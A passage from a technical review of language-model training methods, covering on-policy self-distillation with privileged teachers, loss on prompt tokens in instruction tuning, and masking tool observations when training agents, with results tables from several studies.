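log p_T(v) − log p_S(v) = log [ p(v | x, y*, ŷ_<n) / p(v | x, ŷ_<n) ]

Here x is the question, y* the solution and ŷ_<n the trace so far. At the start of training both copies have the same weights, so the gap measures only how much the solution changes the chance of that token. It is positive for tokens the solution implies and negative for words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a model is less likely to write once it has seen the solution. The student learns to write these words less often, even though it still needs to try alternatives and back out of mistakes.

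Shorter reasoning can still reach the right answer. On a chemistry question from Hübotter and colleagues, a GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong. The SDPO-trained model got it right in 764 tokens. But it wrote only that values like the one asked for typically fall between 2 and 3, then picked the only option in that range without calculating anything. That is a sensible way to guess on a multiple-choice test, but it would be useless without the options.

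Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested the explanation on Qwen3-1.7B. Informed teachers lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "check" both when the student wrote with thinking off, where training helped, and when it wrote with thinking on, where training hurt. When they removed the loss at those words, the student used them about as often as before and was no more accurate. Suppressing doubt therefore doesn't by itself explain the damage. The two settings also differed in trace length and in how much of each trace the loss covered.

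### From a full solution to a bare category

If the harm comes from a teacher that knows too much, showing the teacher less should help. Robert and Qader propose that giving the teacher extra information is safe only when the student could work out that information from what it can see. They borrow the idea from robotics, where a car with only a camera can learn from a driver that knows the exact position of everything, because the car can work out those positions from the picture. By this rule, the bare answer is the riskiest hint, followed by the worked solution, while plans, partial hints and comments on errors are safer.

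Some of the evidence they review supports this. In one comparison, a large teacher trained a small student, which scored 59.5 on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, when the teacher saw only the answer, 63.0 when it saw no extra information, and 71.3 when it saw step-by-step hints without the calculations. In another, showing the teacher the student's own solution with only the wrong steps rewritten beat showing it the reference solution by 5.3 points. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions at every token, including those in correct steps, whereas the corrected solution changed them mainly at the errors.

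Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, made a closer comparison within OPSD. They had a large model reduce each solution to the name of a method, a general way of looking at the problem, or just its mathematical category. The table averages the best scores on the same three competitions.

| What the teacher sees | Average hint length, tokens | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
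| No training | | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named method | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| General framing | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Answer only | not given | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The smallest model did best with the full solution, and the larger two did best with shorter hints. The differences are small, but some held up in repeated runs. Averaged over three runs, the category beat the full solution by 1.0 point at 4B and 0.5 at 8B. A partial solution, made up of the first tenth of the text and the answer, scored 63.9 at 4B.

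For the two larger models, the bare answer did as well as the full solution, which doesn't fit Robert and Qader's ranking, where the bare answer came last. A teacher can hardly learn from a category which step is wrong. Tian and colleagues did not train a student with a teacher that saw only the problem, so most of these gains might have appeared without any hint.

### Does the solution matter at all?

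In the original setup, the teacher sees the solution and has thinking mode on, while the student has neither. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) removed the solution but kept the difference in thinking mode. When tested with thinking off at step 100, students whose teachers had seen only the problem scored higher than those whose teachers had also seen the solution, by 1.4 points at 1.7B, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. Only the 1.7B difference could be chance. At step 20, the students whose teachers had seen the solution were ahead by one to two points. With thinking on, as in the original tests, the differences were small and mixed.

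Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage". Without being given a solution, the model learns to do with thinking off what it could already do with thinking on.

Tests of the teacher suggest why the solution adds so little. On hard problems that the teacher solved at most 3% of the time unaided, seeing the solution raised its success rate to between 41% and 64%. It also made the teacher much better at finishing a trace that contained a mistake. But when the teacher had to judge whether a partial trace was correct so far, it caught only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones. A model can finish a bad attempt by following the solution without noticing where the attempt went wrong. Grading requires noticing the mistake, although a model's stated verdict may not match the information in its token probabilities.

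Zhang and colleagues used a similar control in the original test condition, with thinking on. For each of 5,319 problems, they prepared six versions of the solution, all with the same answer. After 100 steps, a teacher without any solution had improved Qwen3-1.7B by 1.8 points on 384 test problems. The gain was 2.4 points with either the bare answer or the full trace, 3.1 with a polished solution, and 1.7 with the answer to a different problem. The polished solution's advantage is not statistically significant after correcting for testing six versions. With a different model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace gave a clearer gain of 2 points at step 50, but by step 100 the model scored below its starting point with every version tested.

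When Zhang and colleagues replaced the relevant solution with one of the same length from another problem, accuracy fell by about 2 points in each of two single runs, to roughly the level reached without any solution.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the solution has to be correct. A larger model wrote both a correct and an incorrect trace for each problem. On text problems, OPSD improved a 4-billion-parameter student by 1.95 points with either kind. On problems with images, the student gained 3.7 points with correct traces and 3.0 with incorrect ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the image traces gave 2.1 points with correct traces and 0.9 with incorrect ones. On text, fine-tuning on correct traces did worse than fine-tuning on incorrect ones, so correctness wasn't the only thing that mattered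 there.

Radevski and colleagues then compared the directions in which the teachers pushed the student's probabilities, using an agreement score where 1 means identical. For image problems, agreement was 0.77 between two correct traces, 0.72 between a correct and an incorrect trace, and 0.34 between a correct trace and one for another problem. Changing only the final answer left agreement at 0.98. Most of the student's attempts hit the 1,024-token limit before reaching an answer, so a wrong answer had little chance to do harm. The larger model had also solved each of these problems at least once, so the incorrect traces were probably near misses, and the result doesn't show that bad reasoning is harmless.

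He, Li and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, arguing that the teacher only controls how much the student thinks. They kept thinking mode off for both the teacher and student copies of the model. With no cap on the loss, Qwen3-1.7B's answers shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With a very tight cap, the students moved away from the teacher, as in the invented position above, and wrote longer answers, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

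He and colleagues then deliberately trained students to move away from the teacher, by making tokens more likely where the student favoured them more than the teacher did. This took Qwen3-8B to 73.8%. In a stronger version of the method, solutions to unrelated problems worked better than the right ones, scoring 71.5% against a peak of 62.9%. Both kinds of solution made nearly the same words less likely, which suggests that any finished solution in the prompt is enough to make a model sound confident.

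Zhao and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen3-8B with thinking on scored 75.8% on the same test. So the reversed training mostly recovered an ability the model already had, which fits the comparison to a switch. But the claim that the teacher does nothing else is too strong. When the teacher saw only a matching answer, reversed training lengthened Qwen3-1.7B's output to more than 30,000 tokens and raised its best score only from 14.4% to 16.3%. The cap was 500,000 times tighter than the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues used, so the reversal it caused may not occur in their experiments.

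Two results still suggest that the content of the solution matters. Radevski and colleagues' student for image problems was a model that answers directly, so thinking mode can't explain its gain, and giving the teacher a solution to another problem produced only about a quarter of the training signal. Qiu and Agarwal gave the teacher and student the same thinking mode, so without the solution the student would have had nothing to learn at first. Standard OPSD ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below the untrained models. Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts whatever a teacher could predict from the solution without seeing the problem, ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above them. The solution can help, but in the original setup most of the improvement seems to come from the difference in thinking mode.

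### Which tokens should count

OPSD's loss weights every position in the student's trace equally, but a loss mask could give some positions more weight. Robert and Qader argue that only a few positions in a trace involve a real decision, so equal weights let formatting and style take up most of the training. They cite an estimate that keeping only the tokens on which the teacher pushes towards success, roughly half of the total, would make the signal 10 to 15 times better. Nobody can compute those weights during training, because they depend on how the attempt turns out.

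SDPO works better when its grading is more detailed. Hübotter and colleagues averaged its judgments over each whole program, so that every token in a program received the same credit, as in GRPO, and this version still beat GRPO. Grading each token separately worked better, and grading the 100 most likely alternatives at each position worked best.

Several methods use the teacher's uncertainty in place of hindsight. In one that Robert and Qader describe, the student may settle on the token the teacher rates most likely where the teacher is confident, but where the teacher is unsure, an extra loss term makes the student keep assigning probability to all the plausible continuations. Another method, DemoPSD, ignores the teacher wherever it disagrees too strongly with the student, on the theory that the solution has influenced the teacher too much.

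Controlled tests of simpler weightings have been discouraging. For students that write long traces, Zhang and colleagues compared three loss masks: the first 1,024 tokens, the first 4,096 tokens, and four separate stretches of 256 tokens each. The last two seemed about 4 points better than the first when each run used its own best checkpoint. When the runs were compared at the same number of steps, the advantage was less than a point and could have been due to chance.

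Qiu and Agarwal looked at 135 positions where the teacher and student preferred different next tokens. With hindsight, choosing the better token each time would have raised the success rate by an estimated 11.3 points. A model trained to make that choice in advance did no better than chance on new cases.

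## Loss on the prompt: whether to train on the question as well as the response

Most developers habitually give every prompt token a weight of 0 in the loss mask. The few groups that have tested this habit disagree about how much it hurts performance, partly because their datasets differ so much in prompt and response length.

### How response-only loss became the norm

Masking the prompt spread with the open chat models of 2023. Stanford's Alpaca project did it, and so did Wang and colleagues when they compared a dozen public datasets for Tülu. Without masking, the prompts' share of the terms in the loss would vary widely across those datasets. In Flan V2, a collection of older language tasks, prompts average 356 tokens and responses 31, so prompts would supply 92% of the terms. In ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, prompts average 71 tokens and responses 358, so prompts would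 supply 17%.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service partly masked the prompt by giving its tokens a default loss weight of 0.01. OpenAI's rationale was that this could stabilise training when responses are short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, report that the company removed the setting in January 2024 and that they found no earlier study that had tested it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking, which are that loss on the prompt wastes gradient signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them. *BanglaBox* (2026) reports a related problem in a text-to-speech model whose prompt is a recording of the voice to imitate. Without a prompt mask, the model began its output by repeating the first 1.5 to 2 seconds of the recording, and a measure of voice similarity fell from 0.627 to 0.51.

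With text, the mask seems to affect copying much less. Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026), in *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to continue film dialogues in character, given a short biography of each speaker. The main character used a rare word from their own biography in 2.9% of dialogues with loss on the whole sequence, and in 2.7% with loss on only the final turn. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 42%, so nearly all the reduction came from fine-tuning itself.

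*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) found that masking the prompt also lowered the probability that models assigned to prompts. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds that models trained this way may be unable to write user prompts. This rarely matters for an assistant, and a developer who wants a simulated user can reverse the mask and train on the user's turns, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does.

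### What a prompt weight does to the response

Two invented examples have 1,000 tokens each. One has a 900-token prompt and a 100-token response, and the other has a 100-token prompt and a 900-token response. Response tokens have a weight of 1. The last two columns show how much each response token counts in the final loss when the program divides by the total weight, and when it divides by the number of tokens with nonzero weight.

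| Prompt + response | Prompt weight | Prompt's share of total weight | Each response token, dividing by total weight | Each response token, dividing by token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 + 100 | 0 | 0% | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| 900 + 100 | 0.1 | 47% | 1/190 | 1/1,000 |
| 900 + 100 | 1 | 90% | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| 100 + 900 | 0 | 0% | 1/900 | 1/900 |
| 100 + 900 | 0.1 | 1% | 1/910 | 1/1,000 |
| 100 + 900 | 1 | 10% | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |

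The long prompt makes up almost half of the total at a weight of only 0.1, while the short prompt makes up only a tenth even at full weight.

The effect of the prompt weight also depends on the denominator. If the program divides the total loss by the number of tokens with nonzero weight, any prompt weight above zero makes each response token in the long-prompt example count for a tenth of what it did before. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.001 would mainly shrink the response's loss. *PriFT* (2026), which compares ways of weighting individual tokens, notes that such changes of scale alter the effective learning rate, and repeats its main comparison with weights that average 1. Optimisers such as Adam cancel much of a uniform change in scale, but they don't restore the balance between prompt and response.

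### Long prompts, short responses and few examples

The best-known challenge to the habit came from Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*. Their method, instruction modelling, gives the prompt and the response equal weight in the loss. They trained Llama-2-7B on seven small datasets and tested it on 18 standard language tasks, reported as an average score, and on AlpacaEval 1.0, in which GPT-4 compares the model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

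| Training data | 18 tasks, response only | 18 tasks, with prompt loss | AlpacaEval, response only | AlpacaEval, with prompt loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 45.3 | 47.5 | 16.3 | 19.5 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 46.6 | 49.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 45.5 | 48.0 | 21.5 | 30.8 |
| Less Tydiqa | 48.2 | 48.7 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Less MMLU Chat | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Less BBH ICL | 48.3 | 49.2 | 36.2 | 44.2 |
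| LIMA | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1 | 32.9 |

Prompt loss helped in 13 of the 14 comparisons. However, the base model scored 49.3 on the 18 tasks before fine-tuning, and only the LIMA model with prompt loss beat that. On these tasks, prompt loss mostly reduced the damage from fine-tuning. The largest relative gain was on AlpacaEval, where the score more than doubled from 4.4 to 9.8, but the model still lost about nine in ten of that benchmark's comparisons.

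The gains were larger when prompts were long relative to responses and when the dataset was small. Science Literature, whose prompts are about 25 times as long as its responses, benefited more than Tülu V2, whose prompts are half as long as its responses. When Shi and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from Tülu V2, all with prompts about ten times as long as their responses, the gains grew as the number of examples fell.

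They attribute both patterns to overfitting. A model that trains repeatedly on a few short responses can memorise them, and training on the prompts too gives it more text to fit. After training on LIMA, the model trained with prompt loss had a higher loss on the training responses than the model trained without it (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on responses from Tülu V2 (1.17 against 1.32). Its outputs also resembled the training responses slightly less.

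This is good evidence that the response-only model overfitted. It doesn't show that the content of the prompts caused the improvement, because prompt loss also reduces the response's share of each update. A response-only run with a lower learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

Shi and colleagues tested one other remedy, a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the base model. When they trained on Alpagasus Dolly 9k, the penalty raised the average on the 18 tasks from 45.5 to 49.3, but the score on the harder AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 2.28 to 0.04. The model stayed so close to the base model that it barely learned to follow instructions. *SelfAug* (2025) applies a similar constraint only to the input tokens, leaving the response free to change. It reports less forgetting, and results on the target task that match or exceed those of ordinary fine-tuning.

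### A fraction of the loss

Huerta-Enochian and Ko trained two Llama models on each of three datasets at ten prompt weights between 0 and 1, 60 runs in all, and evaluated each run on 13 benchmarks. Two datasets were versions of Alpaca, with responses about three and eight times as long as the prompts. The third was a short-response version that they made by inverting the examples. An inverted example gives an AI's answer to a question, such as who the president of South Korea is, and asks for the question.

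On the short-response data, the prompt weight had a statistically significant effect, and the fitted curve peaked at 0.24. That value is a compromise, because the best weight depended on the type of benchmark. Scores on four benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers were highest at weights of 0.01 to 0.1, where the gains were under two points. Scores on the two benchmarks with long answers were highest near a weight of 1, with gains of about 20 points. On the long-response data, the prompt weight had no statistically significant effect, although the statistical model did not fit those results properly.

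The inversion probably accounts for much of the 20-point gains. In an inverted example, the prompt contains a complete AI response, so loss on the prompt trains the model to write long responses. Training on an ordinary prompt, which contains a question, would not have the same benefit. Huerta-Enochian and Ko repeated the experiment with two more datasets and found the same pattern in the inverted versions, but only a weak upward trend in the originals.

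Huerta-Enochian and Ko's analysis contradicts OpenAI's rationale for the setting, because small prompt weights made the training loss less stable. Small weights did keep the model's parameters closer to their starting values, and weights above 0.1 reduced memorisation of the training responses. Huerta-Enochian and Ko conclude that other ways of limiting overfitting can't replace a prompt weight, but this depends on how they combine the benchmarks. When they rescaled each benchmark's results to run from 0 to 1, the prompt weight led for Llama 2, by 0.894 to 0.837. In a plain average it scored 0.537, below the 0.541 for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

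### Weighted Instruction Tuning

Chatterjee and colleagues also varied the weight on the response. Their Weighted Instruction Tuning loss is

L = − [ λ_p · Σ log p(prompt tokens) + λ_r · Σ log p(response tokens) ] / N

Here λ_p and λ_r are the two weights, and N is the number of tokens whose weight isn't zero. The usual loss has λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1, and instruction modelling sets both to 1. They tried 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for each weight, in every combination except both zero, which makes 35 settings. With five models and three datasets, that came to 525 training runs.

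The best results usually came from a prompt weight between 0 and 0.5 and a response weight between 0.5 and 1. The best setting for each pair of model and dataset scored on average 6.55% higher, in relative terms, than the usual loss. For Mistral-7B trained on a cleaned version of Alpaca, weights of 0.6 on the prompt and 0.4 on the response raised the average score from 53.2 to 64.0.

These gains overstate what a developer could expect, because Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks that they report. Even if all the settings were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above the average by chance. Eight of the 15 gains were under 1.3 points, so chance could explain much of them. The gains of 5 to 11 points for Llama-3-8B and for Mistral-7B on Alpaca are harder to attribute to chance. A fairer estimate comes from their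 further training on pairs of better and worse responses. They kept the weights that had worked best before that stage, and the advantage over the usual loss afterwards was 2.44%.

They also stress that the usual loss was never the best setting for any of the 15 pairs. But if all 35 settings were equally good, any given one would still have about a 65% chance of never being best. Their own counts are more favorable to masking. A prompt weight of zero was best in 32 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, compared with about 11 expected by chance, since only 5 of the 35 settings use it.

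Some of the gains can't have come from training on the prompt. For Mistral-7B trained on Tülu V2, the best prompt weight was zero, which makes the loss differ from the usual one only by a constant factor. The one-point gain must have come from the effective learning rate or from chance.

The results also don't settle which datasets need prompt loss. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight rose with the length of responses relative to prompts, the opposite of what the two 2024 studies suggest. But their rank correlation of 0.5 is almost no evidence of a trend, because they had only three datasets, and with three the correlation can only be ±0.5 or ±1.

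Training only on the prompts of Tülu V2, with no loss on the responses, improved the base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. On the two smaller datasets, it mainly improved how well the models followed precise instructions. Prompts evidently contain something useful for a base model to learn, though ordinary response-only training may teach most of it.

### Mathematics in African languages

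Prompt loss might help most when the model barely knows the language of the question. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 synthetic word problems with step-by-step solutions in nine languages. They compared two runs that differed only in the loss mask, testing both on the same 250 questions in each of seven languages.

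| Language | Loss on prompt and response | Loss on response only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 25.6 | 19.6 | +6.0 |
| Igbo | 22.0 | 23.6 | −1.6 |
| Hausa | 32.4 | 32.8 | −0.4 |
| Swahili | 54.4 | 50.8 | +3.6 |
| Zulu | 24.0 | 21.6 | +2.4 |
| English | 65.6 | 69.2 | −3.6 |
| French | 51.6 | 53.2 | −1.6 |
| **Average** | **39.4** | **38.7** | **+0.7** |

The run with prompt loss led by 12 answers out of 1,750 overall. It was ahead in only three languages, and without Yoruba the response-only run would lead by three answers. Ogundepo and colleagues suggest that the extra loss helps the model understand the languages. The results loosely fit this idea, since English and French, which the model already knew well, both did worse with prompt loss. But the Yoruba result is questionable support for it, because their own check of the training prompts found unnatural phrasing and wrong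 words in Yoruba.

They summed the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, so each response token had the same weight in both runs. This avoids the denominator problem in the worked example.

### When the response is a long trace

These experiments all used ordinary instructions or short solutions, so we can only infer how their results apply to long reasoning traces. If the loss weights every token equally, a 150-token question contributes only 2.4% of the total weight when followed by a 6,000-token trace, roughly the average length for DeepSeek-R1. Training on the question should then make little difference, which is consistent with the results on long-response data.

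Whether to train on the prompt could matter again when the input is long, as with a whole document or repository, or when the mask also excludes the trace and leaves only a short answer to train on. Current practice is still to mask the prompt. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a large model for agents, computes the loss only on output tokens, as do *Motif 3* and *NeoHorse-1*.

### The end token and the template

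Masking the end-of-sequence token by mistake can do more damage than a poor choice of prompt weight. Sequences in a batch need equal lengths, so programs pad the shorter ones and mask the padding from the loss. Many developers reuse the end-of-sequence token as padding, so the mask also covers the real end token and the model isn't trained to stop. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that summarising models trained this way often kept writing, and recommends a separate padding token. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) gives the same advice. If a student model writes long traces, failing to stop could waste thousands of tokens on every question.

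Chat templates also add markers that show who is speaking. These are the same in every example, and Shi and colleagues left them out of the loss even when they included the rest of the prompt. Occasionally, a little loss on fixed text is useful. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) places annotations, written as labels and values, between the prompt and the response. It usually masks both to preserve the variety of values the model learned in pretraining. In 0.3% of examples, it includes the labels in the loss but not the values, which keeps the format stable when the model writes its own annotations.

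### Conversations and averages

When a conversation contains several responses, the developer has to decide which ones to include in the loss. Tülu's mask includes all of them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) does the same for a model that answers directly, but for its reasoning model it includes only the final turn and its trace. This is probably because many chat templates delete old traces from the history, so loss on an earlier answer would train the model to answer without reasoning. To use the earlier turns, the developers split each conversation into as many as five examples, each ending at a different turn, which requires processing the opening several times.

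Between weighting every token equally and weighting every example equally, there is also a middle course. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) puts the options into one formula. If example i has n_i counted tokens, its share of the batch is

n_i^α / Σ n_j^α

Suppose a batch contains the two examples from the table above, with their prompts masked. The responses have 100 and 900 tokens.

| α | Meaning | Short response's share | Long response's share |
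|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every token counts equally | 10% | 90% |
| 1/2 | Share grows with the square root of length | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | Every example counts equally | 50% | 50% |

*Youtu-VL 2.0* uses α = 1 for shorter sequences and 1/2 for sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Counting every example equally has a drawback too, because it encourages brevity, according to *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026). This trade-off is especially severe for a dataset that mixes long traces with one-line answers.

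Nemotron 3 Super showed this trade-off in practice. After a single stage of fine-tuning, the model did markedly worse on tasks with a long input and a short output. Its developers then split training into two stages. The first weighted every token equally to teach reasoning, and the second weighted every conversation equally. This restored the lost performance and kept the reasoning. The second stage also used longer sequences and added long-context data, so the change in weighting may not fully explain the recovery.

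## Loss on tool results and other text from the environment

When an agent uses tools, its training sequence has more than one author. The model writes some reasoning and a query or command, a program runs it and appends the result, and the model continues from there. With x for the task, a for the model's text and o for an observation (text that a tool or environment returns), the trajectory is

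x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_T

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions with a search engine. One question was where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. A model trained without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The model trained with search produced this trajectory, shown with the usual mask.

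| Part of the trajectory | Author | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| The question | dataset | 0 |
| A plan to find the singer, and the query "Curious fragrance information" | model | 1 |
| An encyclopaedia passage naming Britney Spears | search engine | 0 |
| The query "Britney Spears birthplace" | model | 1 |
| A passage naming McComb, Mississippi | search engine | 0 |
| A third query, to check the location of McComb | model | 1 |
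| A passage about McComb | search engine | 0 |
| The answer, McComb, Mississippi | model | 1 |

The model still reads the masked rows. But it isn't always clear which text to mask. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the Search-R1 program appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." This text is in the first person, but the model didn't write it. Jin and colleagues define the mask as 1 for generated tokens and 0 for retrieved ones, so their definition doesn't cover this text.

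### Two reasons for the same mask

In SFT, loss on search results trains the model to write them, so it might invent one and reason from it as if it were real. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this hallucinating the environment, and adds that tool results and web-page code dilute the training signal. The program that runs the agent normally limits the risk of invented results. In Search-R1, it stops the model as soon as the query is complete and inserts the real result. The model could then invent a result only if it wrote one inside its own reasoning or the program failed to stop it after a query.

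In reinforcement learning, the mask follows from the mathematics. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the model's choices and the environment's replies:

p(trajectory | x) = Π π(a_t | earlier text) · Π P(o_t | earlier text)

The model's parameters affect π but not P. After taking logarithms, the gradient of every P term is zero, leaving

∇ log p(trajectory | x) = Σ ∇ log π(a_t | earlier text)

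The policy gradient multiplies this sum by the reward, so observations contribute nothing to the gradient. A program that leaves observations unmasked treats them as the model's choices. It makes the retrieved passages more likely after a successful attempt and less likely after a failed one, even if they were accurate and relevant.

For one attempt, Search-R1 maximises

[ Σ I_t · min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ) ] / [ Σ I_t ]

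Here I_t is the mask, and ρ_t is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. A_t is the advantage, which is positive when the attempt went better than expected. The clip function keeps ρ_t within ε of 1, which limits the size of each update. Jin and colleagues also mask observations in the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

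Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) give a further reason in *RETOOLSQL*, a paper on agents that query databases. The observations are rows of data, so loss on them would reward the model for memorising particular databases.

Masks can also fail without warning. Verma gives the example of Qwen3.5, whose chat template lacks the markers that a common training library uses to find the model's own text. When assistant-only loss is switched on, the library either stops with an error or returns a mask of all zeros, in which case the model learns nothing. Verma recommends checking before training that the mask contains some ones and that it is zero over every tool result.

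### What happened without the mask

Two groups tested the mask in reinforcement learning in 2025. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine with a language model during training to save money and control the quality of the search results. Both groups report the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question-answering datasets.

| Experiment | Algorithm | With mask | Without mask |
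|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| Search-R1, Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | 30.3 | 26.2 |
| ZeroSearch, Llama-3.2-3B | REINFORCE | 36.07 | 34.53 |

The mask improved Qwen2.5-7B's scores on all seven datasets. It improved Qwen2.5-3B's scores on five and slightly lowered them on the other two, so the benefit wasn't quite as consistent as Jin and colleagues say. Both papers also show that rewards during training were lower or less stable without the mask.

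The direction of the effect agrees with the theory in all three comparisons, but its size is uncertain. The tables give one score per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, and other choices changed the scores as much as the mask did. Switching the 7B model from PPO to GRPO, with the mask in place, lowered its average from 43.1 to 35.0. In ZeroSearch, the mask's effect was 1.5 points, about the same as the 1.2 points Sun and colleagues gained by making the search results gradually worse during training instead of mixing good and bad results at random.

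Masking may have had a smaller effect in ZeroSearch because there was less text to mask. ZeroSearch asked its simulated search engine for five documents of about 30 words, whereas Search-R1 allowed up to 500 tokens of retrieved text. A language model's prose may also be easier for another model to predict, which would make the unwanted gradients smaller. Both explanations are guesses, because the two experiments also used different models and algorithms.

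ZeroSearch also puts the correct answer to the user's question in the simulated search engine's prompt, to make up for gaps in the engine's knowledge. The documents the engine writes are therefore conditioned on the answer, and without the mask the student would train on them directly.

### ActObs: training on observations before reinforcement learning

In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), Zhang, Makhija and colleagues challenge the mask in SFT. Their method, ActObs, includes both the agent's actions and the observations in the loss:

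L = − [ Σ_actions log p(y_i | earlier text) + λ · Σ_observations log p(y_i | earlier text) ] / [ N_actions + λ · N_observations ]

An action here means everything the model writes in a turn, including its reasoning. N_actions and N_observations are the numbers of action and observation tokens. Setting λ to 0 gives the usual loss, and ActObs sets it to 1. Both mask the task prompt.

Predicting terminal output may teach an agent something useful, even though it will never need to write that output. To predict what a folder-listing command will print, for instance, a model has to keep track of the files that earlier commands created or deleted. Zhang and colleagues expect this knowledge to help the model choose its next command. The method needs no extra data and no extra passes through the model.

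They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal trajectories written by DeepSeek-V3.2, in which observations make up about 45% of the tokens. They then trained each model with ordinary GRPO on 2,392 other terminal tasks, with no loss on observations. The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, each attempted 16 times. They also tested the models on 225 code-editing tasks in six programming languages, a kind of task that appeared in neither stage of training. The code-editing columns show pass@1, and the last two rows concern ECHO, a variant of GRPO explained below.

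| Training | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@16 | 8B pass@1 | 8B pass@16 | Code editing, 4B | Code editing, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on actions | 4.5 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 24.7 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| SFT on both (ActObs) | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| SFT on actions, then GRPO | 5.6 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 23.6 | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| ActObs, then GRPO | 7.2 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 27.0 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| SFT on actions, then ECHO | 5.9 | 18.0 | 9.6 | 25.8 | 10.2 | 14.8 |
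| ActObs, then ECHO | 5.9 | 20.2 | 11.4 | 24.7 | 9.1 | 14.2 |

The two 4B models were almost equal on Terminal-Bench after SFT, but ActObs was ahead at every number of attempts after GRPO. The 8B results were more mixed. ActObs was 1.3 points behind the action-only model at pass@1 both before and after GRPO, but at pass@16 it went from 2.2 points behind to 3.4 ahead. GRPO raised both scores for ActObs, while for the action-only model it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@16, a narrowing like the one Robert and Qader described for self-distillation.

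### How much the error bars cover

The error bars show one standard error, which is 0.4 points for the 4B pass@1 scores after GRPO. Their 1.6-point gap (5.6 versus 7.2) is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, and amounts to roughly 102 successes in 1,424 attempts instead of 80. The 8B gap at pass@16 is less certain, at about 1.9 standard errors, with error bars of 1.2 and 1.3. The strongest result is the 4.2-point gain in code editing at 4B, which is more than four standard errors.

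Zhang and colleagues computed these error bars by keeping the tasks fixed and resampling the attempts at each one. The error bars therefore cover only chance variation between attempts, not variation between training runs. A second GRPO run from the same checkpoint might give a different gap.

The result also depends on the choice of tasks. At 8B, the pass@16 scores mean that ActObs solved 24 tasks at least once and the action-only model solved 21. Both models solved 19 of the same tasks, so ActObs alone solved five and the action-only model alone solved two. If each of those seven tasks had been equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time.

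### Order, pairing and dilution

Zhang and colleagues tried several other ways of using observations with the 8B model.

| Included in the SFT loss | pass@1 after SFT | pass@4 after SFT | pass@1 after GRPO | pass@8 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 9.2 | 18.2 | 12.3 | 21.0 |
| Actions and observations | 7.9 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 23.6 |
| Observations for one pass, then actions for another | 8.3 | 15.9 | 11.9 | 21.7 |
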